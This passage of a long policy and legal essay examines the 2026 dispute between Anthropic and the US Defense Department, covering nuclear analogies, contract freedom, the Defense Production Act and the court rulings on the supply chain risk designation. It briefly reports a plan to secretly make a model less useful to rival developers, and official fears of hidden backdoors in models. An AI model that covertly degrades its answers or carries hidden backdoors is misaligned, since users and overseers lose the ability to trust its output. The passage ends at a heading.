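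Uranium is also much easier to track than software. Enriching it takes large plants that other governments can spot and bomb, as they did in Iran. The 1946 Act let the Commission distribute fissionable material for research and medicine as long as nobody received enough for a weapon. That approach doesn't work for a model, because anyone who copies the file has all of it. The chips that run the model are more like uranium because inspectors can count them, and Amodei was talking about chips at Davos.

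Finally, a bomb has only one use. Atomic energy has others, but Congress could tell a reactor from a weapon and soon treated them differently. In 1954 it added *42 U.S.C. § 2131*, which forbids anyone to make, possess or use a nuclear facility without a licence, so a licensed company may have one. This ended a state monopoly over reactors that had lasted eight years. An AI model's peaceful uses are harder to separate from its use as a weapon. Mythos, for example, finds the same flaw in a program whether the user intends to repair it or exploit it.

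Thompson's views on open-source AI also fit badly with the nuclear analogy. He thinks the best defence against AI will be more AI, and that openly available models are therefore safer than a few closed ones. Hardly anyone believes that about nuclear weapons. If he is right about open models, no company is likely to hold overwhelming power for long, but if AI does resemble the bomb, open release looks reckless. He can soften either claim, though the case for breaking a company depends on AI resembling the bomb.

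### Whether Anthropic was a rival

Thompson wrote in March that current models were "obviously not yet so powerful that they rival the U.S. military". The June shutdown supports him, because a power that rivalled the American state would not have had to obey it. Anthropic switched off its two newest models because of a government letter, and could only object in public and send senior staff to Washington to argue.

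One of Smith's readers argued more bluntly in the comments on Noahpinion that Amodei cannot become a dictator without physical weapons, because the army can cut the power to his data centres. Another thought this was already out of date, or soon would be, if an AI agent could crash cars or blow up a gas plant. The first reader is right about a company that openly defies the government today, but the threat to cut the power becomes less credible if hospitals, banks and the army come to depend on the same data centres.

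Refusing two uses is also far from seeking sovereignty. Anthropic permitted most military work, could not see how the Department used Claude and offered to help it switch suppliers. In June, Amodei asked for more government power over AI companies, including his own. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026) reports that by September he was uneasy about private control of AI but preferred joint governance to control by the government alone. A cynic could say that a leading company gains from rules its competitors find harder to meet, and a partner in joint governance is not a subordinate. Still, companies that want to escape state control do not usually ask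 the government to take the power to block their products.

Thompson's best evidence against Anthropic came later, from Fable's launch. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* quotes the company's plan to make the model less useful to people developing frontier language models, without telling them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After criticism, it switched to passing such requests to an older model and telling the user. Thompson says the original plan showed that Anthropic was able and willing to secretly alter its models to get the policies it wanted, as the Pentagon had feared.

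The episode counts against Anthropic, because anyone who buys a service that the company runs on its own machines now has a reason to ask what else the company might weaken without saying so. But Anthropic could not have done this to the copies of Claude on the Department's networks, and the plan targeted rival developers, not soldiers. Thompson infers that Anthropic's leaders want "power over everything and everyone", though a company that hinders its competitors may only want to beat them.

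If the fear of private power is sound, it applies to every company that might build a superintelligence. Wiblin argues that a government that really believed companies were building the equivalent of nuclear weapons would deal with the whole industry. It would ask Congress for new powers, worry about incompetent developers and about designs leaking to China, and try to keep AI researchers on its side. The administration instead punished the company that had done most to warn it of the danger and signed contracts with that company's rivals. Wiblin partly agrees with Thompson that AI's power could justify intervention, but he sees little sign that this was the government's motive.

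Thompson can answer that a state facing several powerful companies need not attack them all, because it can bring the others into line by making an example of the one that defies it. That would explain why the government singled out Anthropic, but the other companies would keep their power. Signing the "any lawful use" clause did not make OpenAI weaker, and by its own account OpenAI kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had. If a company became strong enough to rival the state, its signature on a contract would be the kind of promise that Thompson says means nothing without someone to enforce it.

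Any government can make the same argument. If a Chinese lab refused to help Beijing track dissidents, the Chinese Communist Party could say, in Thompson's words or Smith's, that no state can tolerate an independent power and that the lab must submit. This would probably be correct as a prediction, but hardly anyone who makes the argument on Washington's behalf would accept it as a justification in the Chinese case. They must therefore be relying on some difference between the two governments, such as elections, courts or a free press. Their case then depends on the argument from democratic accountability and faces the same objections.

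### The argument as models improve

Birchtree also objected that Thompson wanted to regulate companies based on an unproven forecast. That objection has weakened since March. Mythos appeared the following month, and in June Thompson wrote that if it was not powerful enough to justify drastic action, "the next one will be, or the one after that". Governments often have to act on forecasts. They build flood defences before a flood, and if a company became able to overpower the army, it would be too late to draft a law.

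A defender can therefore make a moral case instead of appealing to what powerful people will tolerate. No private person should be able to overpower the institutions that protect everyone else. Future AI may give whoever controls it that ability, and it may be impossible to take back, so the public should establish control before then. This is a much better argument than "might makes right", and it gets stronger with each new generation of models.

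The argument does not support what the government did in 2026. If it is right, rules should cover every frontier developer, including those that agreed to the Department's terms, and they would be needed even if Anthropic had dropped both restrictions in February. The argument also applies to whoever takes control. If sole command of a superintelligence would make Amodei an emperor, it would also make a president one, so anyone who fears the first outcome has reason to fear the second.

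The hardest question is when the state should step in. The 1946 Act had a physical threshold, a plant's capacity to make enough material for a bomb. Smith would have the state act when AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction, and Thompson when it seems to be on course to rival the military. Neither says how to measure this. Without a threshold written in advance, an official annoyed with a supplier can always claim that it has become a rival power.

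## The argument for companies' freedom to set terms

Anthropic's defenders mostly began with the idea that a sale needs a willing seller as well as a willing buyer. On this view, a company may refuse to sell its product, so it may also set conditions on the sale. The government, like any other customer, may reject the conditions and buy elsewhere. If it punishes the company for proposing them, it interferes with the company's property and turns a contract into an order.

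The right to refuse a sale does not include a right to attach every condition to it. An American landlord, for example, may leave an apartment empty but may not offer it to white tenants only. But no law forbade Anthropic's two restrictions, so the argument depends mainly on whether any law let the government override them.

### Ball's "Clawed"

Dean Ball was the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while he worked at the White House in 2025. Days after the break, he published "Clawed", the fullest statement of the property argument, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He grants that it "does not sound right" for private companies to limit the military's use of technology, but says that thousands of them do. For example, a contract may bar the use of a communications system in certain countries, or a fighter jet's warranty may apply only in certain flying conditions.

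A manufacturer can tell the Air Force that flying a jet above a certain altitude voids the warranty. Forbidding it to fly that high is different, and Ball thinks the military probably should not accept such terms and companies should not propose them. Anthropic's term on autonomous weapons partly resembles the warranty, because the company's stated reason was that current models were not reliable enough. But Ball concedes that both of Anthropic's restrictions feel more like policy than technical limits.

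That concedes much of what Luckey and Michael were arguing. Ball disputes only the claim that the terms were improper. The Biden administration agreed to them, the Trump administration reviewed and accepted them in 2025, and no law permits technical limits in defence contracts while forbidding policy limits. He thinks such a law would be hard to write because the line between technical and policy limits is hard to draw. The surveillance term is the easier of the two terms to classify. It is a policy limit, since Anthropic worried that Claude would do the work too well.

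Ball would prefer a statute on both subjects. He adds that Congress now passes so few laws that anyone who wants a result soon uses whatever legal tool is available, and for Anthropic that was a defence contract. This explains the company's choice better than it justifies it, and Hegseth could offer the same excuse.

According to Ball, the Department had two real worries: that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation, and that its terms might reach the Department indirectly, through contractors whose products ran on Claude. He argues that the rational response was to cancel the contract and announce that such limits were unacceptable. The Department could also have advised its contractors to refuse such limits, or written a procurement rule that banned the limits from classified AI work and gave suppliers a deadline for waiving them.

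Instead Hegseth threatened the company's other business. Ball compares this to the military asking Google for everyone's search data, to use as it likes, and threatening to blacklist the company if it objects. The government might pay, but the owner could neither set terms nor refuse. Ball called this "a kind of usurpation of private property" in an interview with the Hoover Institution (2026).

The charge fits Hegseth's post on X, which barred military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic, but it fits the formal designation less well. The designation shut Anthropic out of national security systems, and Ball's own procurement rule would have kept the company out of much of the same work. His rule, though, would have applied to every supplier, and a company could have complied by waiving its terms, while the designation treated a single company as a possible saboteur.

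Ball told the Hoover Institution that even a narrow ban could reshape an industry. He suggested that Microsoft might never have grown as it did if the Pentagon had barred Windows from its contractors' defence work in the early 1990s. He is probably right about the harm, but harm alone does not prove a violation of property rights, because a large customer can ruin a supplier just by leaving.

### Refusing to buy and threatening to destroy

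Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, accepted that the government may refuse to buy from Anthropic but objected to it threatening to destroy the company for refusing to sell on the government's terms. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* similarly argues that the Pentagon could reasonably reject terms that restricted it, but that it had signed these terms and now wanted to change them rather than keep the agreement or find another supplier.

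Contract law draws a similar line. A buyer may press for better terms by threatening to leave, and most federal contracts let the government end them at any time if it pays for the work already done. But a court can set aside an agreement that one side extracted by threatening a wrongful act. Whether Hegseth's ultimatum was hard bargaining or coercion therefore depends on whether the government could lawfully do what he threatened. The courts have so far split over the designation. No court has ruled on his other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, because the government never carried it out.

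### Commercial licences in federal purchasing

In April four technology trade associations told the D.C. Circuit that suppliers routinely sell to the government on their own terms. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which the other three joined, traces the practice to a 1994 law. Congress told agencies to buy commercial products wherever practicable, to save the time and money of developing and testing their own. Agencies buy these products on the seller's commercial terms and add only the clauses that the law requires or that fit standard commercial practice.

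The associations add that nothing in procurement law lets the Department turn a disagreement over commercial terms into a finding of supply chain risk. They warn that if it can, technology companies will reconsider whether government work is worth the risk. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also expected the blacklisting to show other companies how far the government would go. Even so, three leading labs, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, signed agreements for classified work by May, perhaps partly because they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

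The 1994 law does not give sellers a right to their terms. Under long-standing federal rules, agencies are to accept a software company's usual licence only if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs, and the Department had decided that Anthropic's did not. Claude Gov, which had looser terms for national security customers, was also not an ordinary commercial product. The 2025 deal was a prototype agreement, which Congress has exempted from most procurement law. The brief is good evidence that it was not outlandish for a supplier to set terms, but the Department was still free to reject them.

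### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Suppose the government wants to use an AI model for mass surveillance. The developer's contract forbids that use, and the model has also learned in training to refuse many such requests. The government might order the developer to drop the contract term or to retrain the model to comply.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the Act treats these orders differently. Title I contains two powers. The first lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's. The Department uses it regularly, including for software, but it provides only faster access to the product other customers get. In the example, the government's requests would go first, but the model would still refuse them.

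The second power goes further, letting the president require a company to accept a contract and also allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as the president thinks national defence needs. The government used this power during the Korean War to ration metals such as copper and aluminium. It has rarely used it since, so courts have seldom had to decide what the power covers.

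The government could argue that dropping the contract term doesn't change the product, because the model has the same capabilities either way. The developer could answer that it doesn't sell the model to anyone for mass surveillance, and that its restrictions are part of the service. The Act's regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would clearly win, but that the broad allocation power somewhat favours the government. Anthropic's position would have been especially difficult, because the Department already had copies of Claude and the company would not have had to make anything.

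An order to retrain the model looks much more like a demand for a new product. The regulations let companies reject orders for items they do not supply, again unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Some agencies believe they can compel such work anyway. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, replies that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this. The government's best textual argument is that the Act defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. But the Supreme Court is wary of finding vast powers in ambiguous statutes, and recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

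The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that Congress had chosen not to grant the power. The government would have a better chance against an AI developer, because the Defense Production Act expressly authorises compulsion, whereas the FBI was relying on a general statute about court orders. But the government would face a free speech objection that Apple's case did not settle. If a developer's choices in training are a form of expression, an order to retrain the model might force the company to express values it rejects.

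Joel Dodge, an expert on the Act quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, said it would be "without precedent" for a government to use the Act to dictate a company's terms of service or to make a company produce something it considered unsafe. The lack of precedent gives a court reason for caution, but it does not settle what the Act's words mean.

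The Defense Production Act can be used outside emergencies, although Fortune (2026) objected that the Pentagon was threatening to use emergency powers in a peacetime contract dispute. To issue a priority order, the president need only consider it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). To control the general distribution of a material, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential, and that the military could not otherwise get enough without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would limit Title I, which contains these powers, to declared emergencies and disasters. That would narrow the powers less than it seems to, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

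Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension in its draft of the stopgap spending bill, which extends neighbouring programmes to 11 December. In October the Department of Energy announced new spending under the Act (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), so the Act evidently survived the September deadline. If its extension also ends on 11 December, Congress will have to renew it by then.

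A company that ignores an order under the Act risks criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expected Anthropic to comply under protest and ask a court to block the order immediately. He also pointed out that the threat of an order might be enough to frighten the company into signing, but Anthropic did not sign.

In his statement of 26 February (Anthropic 2026), Amodei called the Department's two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a security risk and the other treated it as essential to national security. The Department could reply that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when it is indispensable, but a government that feared sabotage would be unlikely to order the company it suspected to retrain the model.

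### Youngstown and wartime seizure

In 1952, on President Truman's orders, Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer told the steel companies' presidents to keep running their mills for the government. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that commanding the armed forces did not give him that power. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will.

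The Defense Production Act allowed Truman to requisition property, but the government told the Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

If a president today ordered officials to seize the surveillance model without authorisation from Congress, the developer could therefore rely on *Youngstown*. It could add that Congress once granted a requisition power and later let it lapse. *Youngstown* would not help the developer against a seizure that Congress had authorised, and one surviving law comes close to authorising one. In war, or when war is imminent, it lets the president order necessary military products that a company makes or is capable of making, and take over the company's plant if it refuses. The phrase "capable of making"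 would favour an order to retrain the model. But Congress wrote the law for munitions factories, and a court would have to decide whether a data centre is a "plant" and whether a conflict that Congress has not declared counts as war.

Taking over the premises might not be enough either. Steelworkers could make the same steel for Sawyer as for their old employers, but an AI developer's engineers might resign. Without them, the government could run the existing model but might struggle to produce the next one.

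### Eminent domain

The government can also take private property for public use if Congress has authorised it and the owner gets just compensation. This power, eminent domain, extends to whole businesses. In 1942 the Army took over a laundry company's plant in Omaha to wash soldiers' clothes, kept most of the staff, and gave the plant back in 1946. The Supreme Court later held that the owners could claim compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant.

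If Congress authorized it, the government could probably take both a copy of the surveillance model and the developer's contractual right to restrict its use, since the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets and contracts as property. The model would still refuse some requests, but government engineers could retrain it, as users of open-weight models already do. Compensation would be harder to work out because courts usually award the market price, and a licence that the developer will not sell to anyone has no market price.

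Eminent domain undermines the strongest form of Ball's argument. Americans have never had an absolute right to keep their property from the government or to set the terms on which the government takes it. They do have a right to payment and to a taking authorized by law. Hegseth offered Anthropic a choice between signing and being blacklisted, which is very different from a lawful taking in which a judge sets the price. However, payment would not satisfy a developer that objected to the surveillance itself.

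### Common carriers and utilities

Some businesses must serve everyone. Innkeepers and ferrymen had this duty under English common law, and American legislatures extended similar duties to railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let Illinois cap the prices of Chicago's grain warehouses because a few owners controlled a service that the region's trade depended on. Frontier AI could come to look similar if a few companies controlled a service the economy could not do without.

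A duty of equal service would not by itself give the government a model it could use for mass surveillance, because the developer forbids that use to all its customers. The government would need a regulator to find the term unreasonable. The government might succeed, since a telephone company may not cut off a caller for saying something lawful that the company dislikes. Anthropic's weapons term would be more likely to survive, because carriers may refuse cargo they cannot carry safely.

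Congress has not required AI developers to serve every lawful customer. The government might regret such a requirement, because it would make it harder for developers to turn away people they suspected of planning a cyberattack. In June, the government itself shut down two models because it thought the safeguards on one of them were too weak.

### Unequal bargaining power

The property argument assumes that either side can walk away. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours because it interfered with freedom of contract. But a baker who needed the job could hardly refuse long shifts, and in 1937 the Court changed course and upheld a minimum wage for women. The economist and lawyer Robert Hale had argued in 1923 that an owner's power to withhold what others need is a kind of coercion that the state enforces.

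A company that owned the only adequate model would have strong bargaining power over the government. But the Department found other suppliers, and it also has considerable power as the only large customer for American military AI. If unequal bargaining power justifies interference, it also justifies protecting a supplier from a customer that can threaten the rest of its business. The usual remedy has been a general law, such as the minimum wage, rather than an ultimatum from one of the parties.

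Antitrust law already deals with a related danger, that the leading labs might jointly refuse certain work. In 1983 a group of Washington lawyers who defended poor clients jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this was an illegal boycott, even though the lawyers said they were trying to improve their clients' defence. Labs that jointly refused surveillance work might fare better in court because they would not be seeking higher pay, but each would be much safer legally if it decided alone.

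Freedom to set terms also protects suppliers with bad reasons. It would cover a company that barred the Pentagon from using its model to defend Taiwan because it hoped to sell more in China. Ball would answer that the Department should refuse such terms, but that works only if officials read the contract before soldiers depend on the product.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Many people who opposed Hegseth had spent years asking for more government control of AI. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, mocked them on Twitter for changing sides as soon as they got it. Robert Wiblin, one of his targets, had long called for public oversight of frontier AI. He replies that nobody wanted just any government control. A person can support a law that lets the fire chief close streets for safety and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to let people through.

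The Department's defenders would deny that it was doing anything like taking bribes. A better example, from Wiblin, is someone who thinks cities should decide what people may build but whose mayor is blocking all new housing. That person can believe in the procedure and oppose the result without contradiction. Still, believing in a procedure must commit people to something, normally to obeying a result they dislike until they can change it. Hegseth's demand did not test that commitment, because Congress had not passed it into law.

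Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, yet it would not let the Department decide how to use Claude. Both positions aim to limit what people do with AI, but a company that asks Congress to govern its industry cannot also claim that ownership gives it the last word. If Congress required every AI supplier to accept all lawful military uses, Anthropic could challenge the law in court or give up the business, but it could no longer complain that officials were making up the rules.

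The government's side had also changed its position. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, and Republicans called it overreach. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth was threatening to use the same Act far more coercively.

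## What the courts have decided

The courts have ruled on the measures the government took after Anthropic refused its terms, but not on the government's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act, which it has not carried out. Judge Lin found most of the measures she reviewed illegal on 27 August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the one measure it reviewed on 25 September. Much of the disagreement arose because each court applied a different statute and Lin had more measures to review, including Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors. But the courts also looked at the same events and reached opposite conclusions about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

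### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Congress passed the first law, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it feared that a globalised computer industry left the Department open to attack through the products it bought. In 2012 instructions quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Department described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the 2018 Act and applies to federal agencies generally. Its definition is similar to the first law's but differs on the point that mattered most.

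| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the system | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
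| What the government may do | Exclude the supplier from the Department's national security systems | Bar an agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Notice to the supplier | The usual procedures for barring a contractor do not apply | Notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Which court hears a challenge | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit only |

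Under both laws, the official must also determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

It is much harder to show that Anthropic is an adversary than that it is a person. The verbs differ too. Subverting a system always means working against it, while "manipulate" can be neutral, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument. It can also mean trickery, and the nearby words in the 2018 Act, "sabotage" and "maliciously", suggest that sense. The D.C. Circuit case depended largely on which sense Congress meant.

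### Judge Lin on the government's evidence

Lin's provisional order of 26 March put the parties back where they stood before Trump's post on 27 February. The government appealed but did not ask the appeals court for an emergency stay. Fortune (2026) reports that by a hearing on 30 July, Lin thought the record had "gotten worse for the government".

That record was thin. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures. Michael wrote that the risk began as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and grew in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, became hostile in the press and finally questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He also warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic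 fed it new data, and that Anthropic might have hidden backdoors in it.

The technical claims failed in the lawsuit because Anthropic could not access a model once the Department had installed it. The government's lawyers then argued that future models might contain changes nobody could detect. At the July hearing they called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Department could not evaluate them properly. Lin answered that the Department decides when to install a new model, so it had time to raise any such worry with Anthropic first. The government had also audited its existing Anthropic software for intrusions and did not claim to have found any.

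The remaining question was whether the Department could trust Anthropic. Michael had argued that Anthropic's terms amounted to an operational veto and therefore met the definition of a supply chain risk. Lin held that the 2010 law is about covert acts, such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly for months. She wrote that an "IT vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States" by asking probing questions or sticking to its terms, even if the Department doubts that it can trust the vendor as a result.

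Hegseth had also skipped steps required by law. He asserted that only exclusion would work, but Lin found no sign that he had considered lesser measures. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees without the required discussion of those measures. The government conceded procedural errors but argued that they were harmless, and Lin rejected that argument. This part of her ruling is the hardest to dispute because it does not depend on anyone's motives or on what "adversary" means.

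Thayer, who sides with the government, accepts that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. He is right that commanders need to know what a model will do. That is a good reason to buy a different model, which Lin said the Department was free to do. But the Department needed some reason to expect sabotage before it could use the 2010 law, and uncertainty about a contract term does not meet that requirement.

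### The ban on all business with Anthropic

Hegseth's post barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. A company that made boots for the Army could not have used Claude to answer its customers' emails. Lin called this a "secondary boycott" because it pressured Anthropic through companies that had no part in the dispute.

The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban. Its lawyers asked Lin to ignore the plain words of the post, arguing that Hegseth could not have meant to issue an order that he had no power to issue. But he had never withdrawn it, and in March the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it. Law firms were already telling clients to review their dealings with Anthropic. The Department could also have enforced the ban without announcing anything, by giving no new contracts to companies that ignored it.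 Lin reasoned that if courts could not review an order because the official lacked the authority to issue it, they could never review the orders that most need review.

The government won on a few points. Lin rejected the claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled for agencies that had taken no action against Anthropic. On the rest, she granted a permanent injunction and set aside Hegseth's action, according to *supply chain risk*, a page on the blog Techdirt (Gellis and Masnick, 2026).

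### The D.C. Circuit on "manipulate" and "deny"

On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, a sign that it was leaning towards the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Department obtains vital AI during a war. But it agreed to hear the case quickly. At the argument on 19 May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* notes that Trump appointed both judges.

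The government had conceded in San Francisco that all large models are black boxes, so unpredictability alone did not distinguish Anthropic from other developers. Katsas's majority opinion (available from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse) relies more on what Anthropic deliberately trains into Claude. Katsas cited the company's own executives. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained that Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". Katsas also cited Claude's past refusals and the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

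This is a stronger factual basis than the backdoor theory, because no contract clause could undo what Anthropic had trained into the model. The two courts can therefore agree that the company had no off switch and still disagree about whether it posed a risk.

The legal question was whether shaping a model in this way counts as a supply chain risk if the developer means no harm. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the 2018 Act to stop hostile states and other bad actors. The majority said the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Katsas and Rao used the ordinary meanings of the Act's verbs, which CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out. They took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". On those meanings, a developer that trains a model to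 turn down certain requests manipulates the model's design to deny a function.

Parts of the wording support this reading. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and it chose "any person" over the 2010 law's "adversary". The reading also makes practical sense. If a model refuses a soldier's urgent request in combat, the soldier is in the same danger whether the developer was a saboteur or had moral objections.

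But the neutral meanings cover almost everything a software company does. Every developer skilfully arranges the design of its product, and a company that locks a feature until the customer pays for it declines to allow a function. If the definition includes all of this, it no longer separates risky suppliers from safe ones, and the Secretary has to decide which are which. The majority said it owed the Department "more deference" on national security assessments. The broad definition and the deference would each be fairly modest alone, but together they let an official act without showing any sign of sabotage and without judges checking closely whether the danger is real.

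The courts also differed over whether the Department needed this power, since Anthropic had offered to help it switch suppliers. Cancelling the Department's own agreement with Anthropic would have left Claude in products that the Department buys from others, and the majority found that contractors' use of Claude was part of the risk. The government made the same argument to Lin, who replied that Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum and that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors.

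### Judge Henderson's dissent and other contractors

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom the first President Bush appointed, thought that Anthropic was not a supply chain risk under the 2018 Act. (The Clearinghouse's summary of the case says she argued that it was, but the passages CCIA quotes clearly show otherwise.) Using the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and their "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". "Sabotage", adding malicious functions and stealing data are all things a spy might do, so "otherwise manipulate" naturally means something similar. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe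 a different threat.

Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's reading, a supplier willing and able to enforce a limit on how its product works would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating the product once the Department found the limit unreasonably restrictive. That is an odd result for a law about risk, because an honest supplier that announces its limits would be more certain to fall under it than a suspected spy would.

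Her description goes beyond Anthropic's position in one respect. Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy, so the two restrictions in the contract did not by themselves deny the Department anything. Only the refusals that Anthropic had trained into Claude could do that. If the majority's test depends on what a product does, a supplier with strict terms but a model that does not refuse requests ought to be safe. But the majority counted the contract dispute among its reasons, because the dispute made the Department doubt how Claude would behave.

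The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had joined TechNet's brief in support of Anthropic, argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a tool for coercing suppliers. It also argues that the ruling treats openly stated licensing terms like hidden sabotage. Its members sell software on such terms, so it has reason to expect the worst. The 2018 Act still requires a written finding of necessity, and the Department is unlikely to go through that process over every licence it dislikes. But officials can use the possibility to threaten a supplier, as Hegseth did in February.

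The majority's definition also fits Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI says it runs filters on the Department's use, so if the test is what a supplier does, OpenAI manipulates and denies at least as much as Anthropic did. The Department has not excluded OpenAI, and this ruling leaves that choice largely to the Secretary.

The effects may spread beyond the Department's own systems. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, attorneys at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The designation doesn't require that, but a contractor that uses Claude in its commercial business may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to prove that none of Claude's output reaches military work. If many contractors do this, they will bring about part of the ban that Lin struck down.

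### Speech or a contract term

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing anyone, including companies it buys from, for protected speech. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected and that the government had harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the government did so because of the advocacy.

Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found the motive in the government's own words. Hegseth had complained of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. She also thought announcing the punishment on social media, before any official had made the required findings, made sense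 only as a public example. The government argued that any speech connected to a contract negotiation was unprotected. Lin disagreed because the talks concerned limits on the government's use of AI, a matter of great public interest.

Katsas looked at the order of events, in a passage that the law professor Eugene Volokh reproduces in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had responded with a contract worth up to $200 million. The Department kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January, and acted only after the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. Katsas conceded that Hegseth's post was full of "pungent statements" but read it as a complaint about the refusal.

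Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because it implied that signing would spare the company but staying silent would not. Lin answered that even signing would not have been enough, because the government later told her it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. But the government's lawyers made that argument months afterwards, and Hegseth's offer is better evidence of what he would have done in February.

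Michael's memorandum supports Lin. If the Department cared only about the contract term, he had no reason to count the company's statements to the press as part of the danger. A dispute over military terms may account for removing Claude from military systems, but it does not explain why the Office of Personnel Management had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic should matter. The D.C. Circuit did not have those measures before it. The most plausible explanation is that the refusal led to the exclusion from defence work, and anger at the company's public stand extended the punishment well beyond that. This would only partly reconcile the two rulings, since Lin found that the narrower designation was retaliation too.

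Courts give the government more freedom to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than when it acts as a lawmaker. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a customer does not forbid others to trade with a supplier. She also held that the government would have lost even if it had applied. At the July hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. He would not answer yes or no.

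Henderson did not rule on the free speech claim because she had already found that the 2018 Act did not authorise the exclusion. Of the four judges who have given final rulings, one found unlawful retaliation, two found none and one did not decide the question.

### Notice and a chance to reply

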